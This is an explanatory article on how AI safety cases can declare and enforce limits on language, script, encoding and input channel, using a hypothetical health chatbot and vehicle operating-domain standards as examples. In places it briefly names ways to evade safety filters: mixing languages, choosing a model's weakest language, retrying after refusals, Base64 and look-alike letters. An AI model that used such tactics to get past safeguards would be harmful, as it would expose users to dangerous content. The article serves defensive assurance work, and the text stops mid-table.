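# Declaring and enforcing language and input-channel limits in AI safety cases

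## What is the scope of an AI safety argument?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers and government institutes have recently begun to adapt the method to AI models. The scope of a safety case is the range of conditions that its evidence covers. For an AI system, those conditions include the language people use, the script they write it in, and whether they type, speak or send a picture. Developers have gathered most of their safety evidence from typed text in English and a few other languages, but their safety arguments often don't state this limit.

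Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own, and most recently high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Under this approach, regulators set goals, and those who build or run the system must show how they meet them. Critics point out that there is no robust evidence that the method works as a form of regulation. Habli and colleagues also concede that a safety case can decay into paperwork, a danger that became widely known through the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. A language limit stated in a document but not implemented in the product would be an example of this.

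A much-cited definition of a safety case, from a UK defence standard, limits the claim of safety to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models, sets the same two limits in nearly the same words. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise ties a safety case to a particular training or deployment context. These definitions all require authors to state the conditions under which the system is claimed to be safe. For AI systems, those conditions include the language and form of input, which authors easily overlook.

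### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a chatbot gives health information to the public. Its deployer, meaning the organisation that builds or runs a product on top of somebody else's model, wants to declare it safe in English, Hindi and Swahili, for both text and speech. Hindi speakers may write in Devanagari, the standard script for Hindi, or in Latin letters, as many do on their phones. One harm the deployer worries about is the chatbot telling a user who asks how much of a common painkiller would kill a person.

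In simple terms, AISI says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Engineers often draw these parts as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) also includes symbols for context and assumptions. The table applies all five parts to the chatbot, with an imaginary test of 2,000 requests as the evidence.

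| Part | Name in GSN | What it is | In the chatbot's safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | A statement that is either true or false | The model refuses harmful requests |
| Argument | Strategy | The reasoning that connects a claim to its support | A model that refuses a broad sample of harmful requests will refuse others like them |
| Evidence | Solution | A reference to a test result, inspection or analysis | The model refused 98% of 2,000 harmful health requests |
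| Context | Context | Information that readers need to interpret the claim | The model's version; the deployer's list of what counts as harmful |
| Assumption | Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | Users' requests resemble the test requests |

Suppose the testers typed all 2,000 requests in English. Nothing in the table is false, but the assumption in the last row is much broader than a reader would guess. It covers a woman in Mombasa who speaks Swahili into her phone and a student in Delhi who types Hindi in Latin letters, although the testers tried neither kind of request.

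Under the standard, an author who searches for more evidence and still cannot support a claim should bound the claim more carefully, accept that the bounded claim is weaker, and then work back up the structure to see which higher claims still stand. For the chatbot, "the model refuses harmful requests" becomes "the model refuses harmful requests in typed English". The claim one level up, that the chatbot does not give its users dangerous instructions, now holds only for users who type English. The top claim, that the chatbot is acceptably safe for the public in India and East Africa, is the one the deployer most wanted to make, and it no longer has the support it needs.

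The narrower claim leaves open whether the model is safe in Hindi or Swahili, and recent measurements suggest that a developer cannot settle this by guessing from the English result. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations (a configuration is one model at one setting of how randomly it picks its words). OpenAI's GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, which fits the usual expectation that safety training works less well outside English. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including every one from xAI's Grok family, failed most often in English.

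*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared 12 South Asian languages and found that safety verdicts on identical prompts agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. This figure measures inconsistency rather than danger, since a verdict can change in either direction. Such low agreement still makes it hard to test in one language and claim safety in a dozen.

### Languages, scripts and channels

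The phrase "in typed English" is imprecise because English has many dialects, varieties used in a particular region or social group that differ in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, notes that the vast majority of research on safety and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) concerns English, and Standard American English in particular. Tests in that variety are weak evidence of how a model will behave with Nigerian or Scottish users, even when those users write in English.

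A script is a writing system. One language can have several, and writing a language in the letters of another script, such as Hindi in Latin letters, is called transliteration. An encoding is the code by which a computer stores those letters as numbers. Nearly all software now uses Unicode, a standard that gives each character of the world's major scripts its own number. A user can also disguise a sentence in another code, such as Base64, which turns any data into a string of Latin letters, digits and a few symbols. Unicode CLDR's *Language Support Levels*, from the project that supplies language data to software makers, lists what a platform needs before people can read a language on it: characters in Unicode, available fonts, and a system that can render the script. In software, "supports Hindi" has an established meaning that doesn't include safety, so a phone can support Hindi even if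 nobody has checked how the chatbot behaves in Hindi.

People also mix languages within a message or conversation, which linguists call code-mixing or code-switching. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) note that this is the normal way to communicate in many African settings. Attackers also mix languages to get past filters that developers trained on one language at a time. A scope that lists English and Swahili therefore leaves a reader unsure whether it covers a sentence that contains both.

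The input channel, or modality, is the form an input takes: typed text, speech, an image, a video or a file. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech available for training and testing, regardless of how many speakers it has. Zhang and colleagues, for example, class Swahili as low-resource, although tens of millions of people speak it.

Many products also run a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Guards have language limits too. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one built for Southeast Asian languages and another built for Singapore and trained partly on Singlish, the local mixture of English with other languages. When a product fails in some language, either the main model or the guard may be at fault. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber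 Risks* (July 2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, says it is unclear whether safety losses outside English come from the model, the classifiers around it, or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. The claims "the model refuses harmful requests" and "the chatbot blocks harmful requests" may therefore differ in scope.

### Why the limit goes unstated

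Software usually shows an error message when it is given something it cannot handle, such as a file it cannot open. A language model accepts almost any text and responds, often fluently. If a user switches from English to a language that was not tested, such as Tamil, neither the user nor the deployer sees any sign that the model is being used outside the tested conditions.

Providers' documentation describes a different boundary, based on how well a model performs in each language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* states that the company's Claude models handle most world languages that use standard Unicode characters. It says that performance varies by language, but that Claude keeps "meaningful capabilities" even in languages with few digital resources. It also advises customers to submit text in its native script rather than in transliteration, which matters for the many Hindi speakers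 who type in Latin letters. This guidance is useful, but a deployer cannot use it to determine in which languages there is evidence that the model's refusals work.

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. About half of the papers that studied only English never named the language, while every paper on another language did. Authors seldom think to mention English because it is the default, so findings about English prompts are presented as findings about language models. A safety case that cites such a paper inherits the omission. The review also found that the gap between English and other languages in safety research is growing, and affects even languages often considered high-resource.

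Safety cases have a related weakness. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 112 studies and found that authors usually make conditional claims backed by test results, but many do not specify how much the tests cover, or how recent and independent the evidence is.

Safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) leave most languages untested. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual ones cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, or less than 0.3%. The benchmarks in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues are consistent with this range: XSafety covers 10 languages, LinguaSafe 12, ML-Bench 14 and PolygloToxicityPrompts 17. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English.

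A percentage of languages exaggerates the gap in coverage because speakers are very unevenly distributed across languages and the benchmarks favour widely spoken ones. But it also understates the gap, because a language counts as covered however few of its dialects, scripts or channels the prompts include. The chatbot's deployer would soon face this problem. MultiJail, the set of written prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, includes Swahili but not Hindi, while XSafety includes Hindi. Success on either would provide little evidence about safety with spoken input.

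### Declaring, enforcing and supporting a scope

No developer will test a chatbot in depth in all of the world's 7,000 languages, so every honest safety case for a chatbot has a language limit. Handling that limit involves three separate tasks. Declaring a scope means stating which languages, scripts, encodings and input channels the evidence covers. Enforcing it means building the product so that an input outside the scope does not simply get an ordinary answer. For example, a deployer might add a language gate, which checks the input's language before the model replies, and a fallback for inputs that fail the check. Supporting a scope means producing evidence that the system is acceptably safe in each listed language and channel.

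A team can do any one of these and neglect the others. A deployer may declare a scope without enforcing it, as when the chatbot's website lists English, Hindi and Swahili but the model still answers medical questions in Tamil. Or a gate may reliably admit Swahili and block Tamil, though nobody has tested how the model handles dangerous questions in Swahili. Testers may also examine spoken Hindi carefully, but if the safety case only states that "the model refuses harmful requests", a reader cannot tell the well-tested language from the untested ones.

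Lee and colleagues call a claim constrained when it holds only within stated bounds of context, modality or data. Their example is a system that is safe with "text-only inputs" from internal sources and authorised employees. They say such claims require "evidence of boundary enforcement". This affects how an author should treat a statement such as "users write in English, Hindi or Swahili". As a GSN assumption, it needs no support, but it becomes false as soon as someone writes in Tamil. If the author rewrites it as a claim about the product ("the chatbot gives ordinary answers only to inputs in English, Hindi or Swahili"), it needs its own evidence, such as the gate's error rates. The deployer then needs evidence about both the chatbot's behaviour within the boundary and how well the boundary is enforced.

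Limits on input channels are easier to enforce than limits on languages. Lee and colleagues treat a system that cannot process images or audio as a separate type, in which safety depends on a missing capability. A deployer can make a system unable to process audio by leaving out the microphone button and the speech software behind it. There is no comparable way to remove Tamil from a model that learned it in training, so a language limit has to depend on some check that can fail.

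Engineers of automated vehicles have long worked with such limits, which they call the operational design domain, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes using the concept for AI systems in general. Habli and colleagues, who draw on the same engineering tradition, split the claim that a system is sufficiently safe into two supporting claims, one for operation within its defined context and one for operation outside it. Under that structure, the chatbot's deployer also needs a safety argument for Tamil, even if it is only that a Tamil speaker who describes an overdose will get an emergency number and no medical advice from the model.

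## How far does the comparison with a vehicle's operating limits hold?

The operational design domain (ODD) of a self-driving shuttle is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as fixed city routes in daylight, at low speed and without snow. A declared scope of languages and input channels resembles this kind of limit, and much of the engineering practice around ODDs transfers to it. But some of that practice relies on facts about roads and weather that have no counterpart in language.

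### How engineers set and watch a vehicle's limits

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines the operational design domain (ODD) in J3016. The definition covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. In 2021 SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technically equivalent version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 it can also bring the vehicle to safety without that person, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere.

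ISO 34503 (2023) sets out how to list the conditions under three headings: scenery (such as junctions and road surfaces), environmental conditions (such as rain, wind and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The writer of the list includes or excludes each condition, or allows it only in combination with others, and must draw the boundaries objectively. For example, a limit in millimetres of rain an hour is better than "light rain".

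ASAM, an association that writes data formats for the car industry, wants every listed attribute to fall either inside or outside the ODD. It accepts that the list of attributes can never be exhaustive, so an ODD is complete only relative to the list it is based on. The same would be true of a chatbot's scope. If the list has no entry for scripts, the scope can look complete without settling whether it covers Hindi written in Latin letters.

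ISO also separates what a system is designed for from what it will meet. The table applies its three terms to the health chatbot.

| ISO's term | For a vehicle | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The conditions it is designed for | English, Hindi and Swahili, by text and speech |
| Target operational domain | The conditions where it will be deployed | Every language in which people in India and East Africa ask about their health |
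| Current operational domain | The conditions around it right now | The language and channel of the message that has just arrived |

ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk when the target domain is wider than the design domain. For the chatbot, the part outside the design domain includes Tamil, Bengali, Kikuyu and hundreds of other languages.

ISO 34503 does not include requirements for monitoring. Under J3016, the automated system does the monitoring from Level 3 upwards. A Level 3 system must determine whether it is about to exceed its limits and ask the user to intervene in time, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. EVKX's technical explainer *Operational Design Domain* lists signals a car can use for this monitoring, including weather data, road classification, speed and the health of its sensors. It adds that the system needs margins so that it can respond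 before a condition becomes unsafe.

J3016 uses the term "fallback" for the response to leaving the ODD. At Level 3, the person takes over driving, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking them to do so. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. A minimal risk condition is "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless city vehicle has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for emergency assistance. In other circumstances, the vehicle might stop in its lane. A 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society calls the concept ambiguous, and the range of permitted outcomes is wide.

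Two notes in the standard matter for chatbots. The first is that driving and performing the fallback are distinct functions, and a system capable of one may not be capable of the other. The second is that a vehicle may temporarily operate outside its ODD during the fallback.

### Aviation's demand for coverage

Aviation regulators go further by asking developers to show that their evidence covers the whole domain. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to check that a trained model stays stable throughout its ODD when its inputs fluctuate, for instance because of sensor noise. These checks must cover normal, edge and corner cases. Applicants should also test adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the expected distribution. They then verify the developer's bounds on how well performance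 carries over to unseen data, and confirm that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate.

EASA uses the term "operational design domain" (ODD) differently from carmakers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) explains that the agency calls the limits of the whole system the "operational domain" and reserves "ODD" for the part that contains the machine-learning model. The ODD gives ranges and distributions for each parameter, so a developer can check whether the training and test data represent real use.

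A language scope would be much more informative if it gave the distribution of inputs within each language. A deployer might find from its records that most Hindi messages arrive in Latin letters, with erratic spelling and a few English drug names. A test set of well-edited Devanagari would then cover Hindi as listed but miss most of the messages users send. EASA's guidance specifies what applicants should demonstrate but largely leaves the method to them, so it contains no ready procedure for a chatbot. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

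### Khlaaf's extension to AI in general

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, proposes extending operational design domains (ODDs) beyond vehicles. Khlaaf objects that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties but not where people will use it, and argues that a model offered for everything poses too many risks for anyone to assess. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify specific aircraft designs against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

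The proposed ODD has five categories:

- **Application or domain**, such as human health, law or finance.
- **Users and agents**, from end users to the people who label training data.
- **Vector**, meaning the parts of a system through which harm can arise: sensors, data, the model, software interfaces and deployment.
- **Protected characteristics**, such as age, disability, race and religion.
- **Assets**, such as data, computing power and money.

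The taxonomy lists language under protected characteristics. It lists inputs and outputs under "interface", a subdivision of vector, and input data separately under data. It does not connect the language of an input to the channel through which the input arrives.

Khlaaf includes protected characteristics because most harms from deployed AI systems fall disproportionately on protected groups. Assessors fill in a row for each hazard, with a field for every category. One sample row concerns a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers in patients with darker skin because its training data under-represented them. The category is health, the vector is training data and the characteristic is race. An assessor could write a similar row for a chatbot that gives Tamil speakers worse advice.

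Such a row records who may be harmed, but it doesn't establish whether a Tamil message is within the system's limits. Operating conditions describe each input rather than the person who sends it, so they can change while the person's protected characteristics stay the same. A Kenyan nurse, for example, may type English at work, speak Swahili at home and mix the two when texting a friend. Khlaaf invites users of the taxonomy to add categories, so a deployer could keep language where it is, as a reminder to look for unequal harm, and also list it as an operating condition.

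More recent work has not filled the gap. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the operational design domain (ODD) to agents built on language models and gives it five dimensions: physical, perceptual, contextual, governance and social. Language isn't one of them, although these agents take their instructions in language.

### Where language differs from weather

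A car can measure rain with a dedicated sensor. A chatbot has no separate instrument for language and must infer it from the same message the model is about to answer. If that message is short, misspelt or deliberately disguised, the language check and the model may both misread it. Cars also have to infer some conditions, such as roadworks, from camera images, but they can combine those images with maps and weather reports, whereas a user's first message of three words may come with no other evidence of its language. The error rate of language identification has to be measured.

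Boundaries are harder to draw, too. Rain comes in degrees, but the degrees lie on one scale, and an engineer can pick a point on it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, show how far numbers can take this. They treat each recorded operating condition, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed, as a point in space. Around each point they place a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the heights of these curves at a new condition x, its overall score is

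a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

Two nearby records that contribute 0.6 and 0.5 give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using held-out data and a stated limit on how many conditions may be wrongly excluded. If a condition known to be outside the ODD reaches the threshold, the method shrinks the curves responsible until the score falls below it.

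All of this depends on a meaningful measure of distance. An altitude of 3,000 feet is close to 3,100 feet, but there is no agreed scale for the distance between Hindi and Tamil, or for placing a sentence that is half English. Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in writing because their standard scripts differ, but their everyday spoken forms are so similar that a listener may be unable to tell which one a caller is using. A developer could use a neural network to convert sentences into numbers and then apply the method. However, Christensen and colleagues chose not to rely on learned detectors, because such a detector would need its own assurance and therefore another ODD. A language gate based on machine learning has the same problem.

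A car's weaknesses don't affect which weather it meets, so engineers can estimate how often a vehicle will meet each condition and weight the test results accordingly. One purpose of ASAM's format is to help them quantify that exposure. But someone trying to extract dangerous instructions from a chatbot can pick the language in which it is weakest. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 90% in Swahili, and Swahili makes up 5% of traffic. Its refusal rate weighted by traffic is about 98.6%, but an attacker who writes only in Swahili faces a 90% rate and can try again after each refusal. For misuse, a safety case therefore needs the result for the worst language in scope, because the average can mislead. For accidental harm to ordinary users, the weighting still makes sense, although it can hide poor results for a small group.

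A model outside its scope also tends to keep answering as normal. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave models a narrow purpose and tested, in several languages, whether they would refuse questions outside it. All the models did poorly, even the strongest, though reminders added to the prompt improved refusals substantially. The test concerned topics rather than undeclared languages, and newer models may do better, but the results give little reason to expect a model to detect and stay within a boundary by itself.

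Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper can add phrases that nobody spoke, which in medical records can produce a wrong list of prescribed drugs. Such errors are harder for a clinician to notice because the transcript's sentences are well formed. A health chatbot that accepts speech could make the same kind of mistake before the language model receives the question.

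The minimal risk condition has no obvious equivalent for a health chatbot. The chatbot can always stop answering, but silence isn't safe for a parent whose child has just swallowed a bottle of tablets. The user can't take over as a Level 3 driver can, because people ask a health chatbot about things they don't know. A helpline nurse could take over, if the nurse speaks the user's language. The two notes in J3016 apply here. The fallback must work outside the declared scope, because a message telling a Tamil speaker to call an ambulance has to be in Tamil or some other form the person can understand. The fallback is also a separate function, so good results in English, Hindi and Swahili are no evidence that it works outside that scope.

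Finally, a chatbot's answers can change the conditions it operates in, whereas a car's steering does not change the weather. A chatbot may answer an English question in Hindi, and that answer then becomes part of the conversation it responds to next. Vehicle standards offer a partial precedent for limiting output, because an ODD can limit the vehicle's own speed as well as the conditions around it. A scope could similarly limit the language of a chatbot's answers, with a separate check on what the model produces.

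### What carries over

None of these differences removes the need for explicit limits. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) holds that all software, including machine learning, has an ODD because of how it is designed. On that view, the chatbot has limits whether or not its deployer writes them down, and users will discover the unwritten ones by accident. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* adds that acting outside the ODD voids every later guarantee, however capable the system is. Under that rule, a model's ability to write good Tamil does not justify treating Tamil as covered.

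Monitoring also applies to language inputs, though less should be expected of it. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that road traffic is an open world in which almost anything can happen, so the boundaries of a vehicle's operational design domain are uncertain and the vehicle needs monitoring. Language is at least as open, so a deployer has to keep monitoring inputs after launch, even if the language gate did well in testing.

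Chatbot developers, like vehicle makers planning for an exit from operating limits, must decide in advance what happens to an out-of-scope input, although stopping is rarely enough for a chatbot. They can also derive tests from the declared conditions, as vehicle makers do. ISO calls for test scenarios inside the operational design domain, outside it and at its boundary. For the chatbot, that means dangerous questions in Swahili, the same questions in Tamil, and others in a mixture of Swahili and English.

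### Micro-ODDs and the general-purpose objection

A domain that is too varied to assure as a whole can be divided into smaller parts. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) proposed dividing a vehicle's ODD into many small regions, called micro-ODDs, each with tight bounds on the quantities that matter for safety. The paper focused on the distance a car must keep from the one ahead. A single distance that is safe in every permitted condition must be long enough for the worst one, such as an icy slope, so it is needlessly long on a dry, flat road. With micro-ODDs, engineers calculate the worst case for each region separately. Everything outside the ODD is treated as a "defensive region", where the vehicle operates as safely as it can.

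Bloomfield and Rushby apply the idea of micro-ODDs to guards, the simpler systems that monitor an AI component and can override it. In heavy traffic, a forward radar linked to the emergency brake may be an adequate guard. On a highway, a guard that uses cameras to look further ahead and adjusts the speed would work better. A detector identifies the current micro-ODD and selects the matching guard. They expect this approach to produce fewer false alarms and less disruptive interventions than using one guard everywhere.

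The chatbot's scope divides into seven such regions: typed and spoken English, typed and spoken Swahili, spoken Hindi, and typed Hindi in each of its two scripts. A guard tuned to Hindi in Latin letters should work better there than one built for all languages, and the deployer could put most effort into the regions with most users. The detector is the weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby require it to be assured, and think its task on the road is simple enough that it might not need AI. That is plausible for scripts, because Devanagari characters have their own Unicode numbers and a short rule can find them. Telling romanised Hindi from English or Swahili is harder, and a wrong label sends the message to the wrong guard. A message in two languages belongs to no single region. The deployer could run both guards on it, but this would cause more false alarms.

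Bloomfield and Rushby themselves raise a broader objection, that a general-purpose product cannot be bounded in this way. Engineers can foresee the hazards of a system with a specific function, but for a general assistant they would have to consider every function it might perform and every setting in which someone might use it. A guard also lacks the context needed to distinguish acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. A request to rewrite a text could come from someone who struggles with English or from a student who wants to plagiarise. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into guards cannot provide assurance for general-purpose tools. Khlaaf takes a compatible position, calling for a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

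The objection is sound about uses, and a language limit does not answer it, because an assistant restricted to English can still be asked for anything expressible in English. But the objection gives no reason to leave the languages unstated, since even a general assistant can have a finite list of tested languages. The comparison fits the health chatbot better because both its uses and its languages are limited. In Bloomfield and Rushby's own example, a system for medical advice has no need to query its model about how to make chemical weapons, and its designers should make sure that it can't. A model offered for any task in any language resembles a Level 5 vehicle, which has an unlimited ODD according to ISO. Such a model has no boundary to monitor, and no finite set of tests could cover every task in every language.

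## How can a safety claim name the languages, scripts and input channels it covers?

A safety claim that covers "English, Hindi and Swahili, by text and speech" is too vague to test or enforce. Two readers could disagree about whether it includes Hindi in Latin letters, the Swahili of eastern Congo or a photograph of a prescription. Standard codes for languages and scripts settle some of these questions. Others, such as how much English a Hindi message may contain, have no code, so the safety case has to define those limits in words.

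### Codes for languages and scripts

ISO 639-3 assigns three-letter codes to all known languages, living and extinct, such as hin for Hindi and tam for Tamil. An older list, ISO 639-1, has two-letter codes for fewer than 200 languages. ISO 15924 assigns four-letter codes to scripts, such as Deva for Devanagari and Latn for the Latin alphabet.

Software combines these codes in a format called BCP 47, which Phillips and Davis (2009) set out for the internet in *Tags for Identifying Languages*. A tag begins with the language, using the two-letter code if there is one. A script, a region and a registered variant can follow. For example, hi-Deva is Hindi in Devanagari, hi-Latn is Hindi in Latin letters, and en-IN is English in India. Phillips and Davis advise leaving out the script when it adds no information, as in English, which nearly everyone writes in Latin letters. The script does add information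 for the chatbot's Hindi, because the deployer needs separate evidence for each script.

In a language tag, a region code limits the language to its use in one place but does not name the local language. For example, de-CH means German as used in Switzerland, while Swiss German has its own code, gsw.

The codes for Arabic (ar) and Chinese (zh) each denote a macrolanguage, a group of languages that also have their own codes (28 for Arabic and 19 for Chinese). Ethnologue's *Arabic*, an entry in a catalogue of the world's languages, explains that the category reconciles contexts that treat Arabic as one language with others that treat it as several. Phillips and Davis warn that languages under one macrolanguage may differ more than French and Spanish do, and that speakers of most Chinese languages cannot understand one another's speech. The claim "the model refuses harmful requests in Arabic"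 might therefore rest entirely on prompts in Standard Arabic, the language of news and textbooks, while users in Casablanca type Moroccan Arabic. A claim that specifies only "Chinese" doesn't show whether the testers used Mandarin or Cantonese, or simplified or traditional characters.

The chatbot has this problem too, because Swahili is a macrolanguage with two members, Swahili proper (swh) and Congo Swahili (swc). The standards also conflict over what its two-letter code means. Under BCP 47, sw covers both members, and Phillips and Davis recommend the more specific code. The Unicode Consortium uses sw for Standard Swahili only, just as it uses ar for Standard Arabic and zh for Mandarin. Software that follows the Consortium's rules replaces swh with sw, so a deployer who writes swh in the safety case may find sw in the product's logs, where another reader could take it to include Congo Swahili.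 The scope statement should specify which meaning applies.

Codes can also change their meaning. *Codes for the representation of names of languages*, a summary of the ISO standard by Britain's national standards body, BSI, notes that codes may be added, revised or deprecated. Phillips and Davis promise that a valid tag's meaning will never narrow, but they allow it to broaden. Broadening keeps a library catalogue's old labels true, but it can stretch a safety claim beyond what was tested. The code apc, for example, used to mean North Levantine Arabic and now also covers South Levantine, which people speak in Jordan and the Palestinian territories. A safety case that declared apc before the merger would now seem to cover South Levantine, even though nobody had tested it. A scope statement should therefore give the date of the code list it uses.

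### Where speakers disagree

People can apply the same exact codes differently. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, asked more than 80 volunteers to mark the language of lines taken from web pages. The volunteers disagreed on 2,137 (3.2%) of the 67,625 lines that more than one person labelled. Some of these disagreements were mistakes with English website text such as "Post a Comment". Without them, the rate falls to 2.3%.

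Arabic accounts for most of the disagreement. Volunteers gave 1,218 lines two different labels that were both kinds of Arabic. In 746 of these cases, the labels were "Arabic" and "Standard Arabic", which are both correct because one contains the other. In another 283, the labels were Standard and Egyptian Arabic, and the volunteers did disagree about the boundary between them. Chinese had the same kind of overlap, with 77 lines labelled both "Chinese" and "Mandarin".

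The low overall rate probably understates the difficulty. Each volunteer chose a language and then saw documents that software had already sorted into it, which makes agreement more likely. Only 12.9% of all lines had more than one labeller, and many languages had a single volunteer, so disagreement was impossible. In a safety case, two competent reviewers may sort the same Arabic test set differently and count different numbers of tests for each dialect.

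Some developers respond by merging the disputed labels. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of a language-identification tool that combines eight Arabic dialects under one label because the previous version confused them. A language gate built on this tool cannot enforce a chatbot scope that includes Egyptian Arabic but excludes Moroccan. The deployer would have to test the chatbot in both dialects or find a tool that separates them.

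Script can also cause labelling errors. The previous version of the tool could recognise Serbian only in Cyrillic, although many Serbs also write in Latin letters. Fedorova and colleagues examined a large web collection labelled with that version and found that half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin script. A tool that could recognise Hindi only in Devanagari would likewise mislabel romanised Hindi as another language.

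Published scores can hide such errors. To compare tools with different labels, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues reduced every tag to its language, a rule that turns both hi-Deva and hi-Latn into Hindi. A single score for Hindi is therefore weak evidence for a scope that lists the two scripts separately. They also found that existing tests overestimate accuracy on web text.

### Mixed languages and dialects

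The BCP 47 code mul marks content in several languages without identifying them. The Unicode Consortium offers a tag for mixed languages that identifies each one. For example, hi-Latn-t-en-h0-hybrid describes Hindi mixed with English and written in Latin letters, where Hindi supplies the grammar and most of the core vocabulary. If English supplies these instead, the tag lists English first.

Romanised Hindi contains so much English that its tag, hi-Latn, already implies a mixture. The Unicode Consortium's *CLDR 41 Release Note* describes the project's own hi-Latn data as "Hinglish". If a tester translated English prompts into pure Hindi and spelled them in Latin letters, the prompts would fit the tag literally but would not reflect how people write romanised Hindi.

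Unicode's hybrid tags allow only two languages and don't record the proportion of each, so a scope statement has to add it. One simple measure is the share of English among the words that clearly belong to one language, leaving out names and numbers. For example, in the message "Bahut headache hai, kitni paracetamol safe hai?" ("Bad headache, how many paracetamol are safe?"), two of the six words other than the drug name are English ("headache" and "safe"), so the share is about 33%. In a message this short, changing one word moves the share by 17 percentage points, so the measure works better for describing a test set than for deciding whether to admit a single message. It also gives every word equal weight, although the dangerous part of a request may be its one English word.

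Adding a region or variant to a language tag can describe some dialects, as en-KE does for Kenyan English. Others have their own language codes. India's census counts Bhojpuri speakers under Hindi, but Bhojpuri has its own code, bho. A deployer who takes the number of Hindi speakers from the census and the test prompts from standard Hindi will therefore overstate how many people the evidence covers. If no suitable code exists, the author should describe the variety in words and say where the testers came from.

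### Encodings and channels

Computers can store the same visible text in different ways. Software can store the first letter of the Hindi word for poison, ज़हर (zahar), either as one character or as a plain letter followed by a separate dot. The two versions look identical on a screen, but a filter that compares stored characters will treat them as different words. Unicode normalisation converts both to the same sequence, but it does not restore the dot when people leave it out, as many do. Its standard forms also do not change Cyrillic letters into the Latin letters they resemble, so a user can still disguise an English word with look-alikes.

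A few languages have competing text encodings. Some Burmese text, for example, uses Unicode's Myanmar characters in a non-standard way that displays properly only in the Zawgyi font. The Unicode Consortium gives this encoding a separate script code, Qaag. A safety claim that lists Burmese should state whether it includes Zawgyi text.

A scope statement needs to list deliberately encoded text separately, because a list of languages alone does not show whether such text is covered. Phillips and Davis reserve the code zxx for content without a language, including program code and files of character codes. A Tamil question in Base64 looks like such a file, but a model may decode and answer it.

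The codes can partly specify the input channel. The Unicode Consortium uses Zxxx for unwritten content, so hi-Zxxx means spoken Hindi, while hi alone covers both written and spoken Hindi. A deployer who has tested only typed messages should therefore not declare hi alone.

Language tags don't distinguish typed Devanagari from Devanagari in a photograph. Someone might type "How many of these can I take?" in English and attach a picture of a packet labelled in Tamil. A claim limited to typed English would cover the question but not the label, which determines the answer. The claim therefore has to list the routes by which words can reach the model: typing, pasting, transcribed speech, text read from an image and text extracted from a file.

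### Four meanings of "supported"

A provider's list of supported languages may look like a ready-made scope, but "supported" can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What someone did | What it suggests about Swahili |
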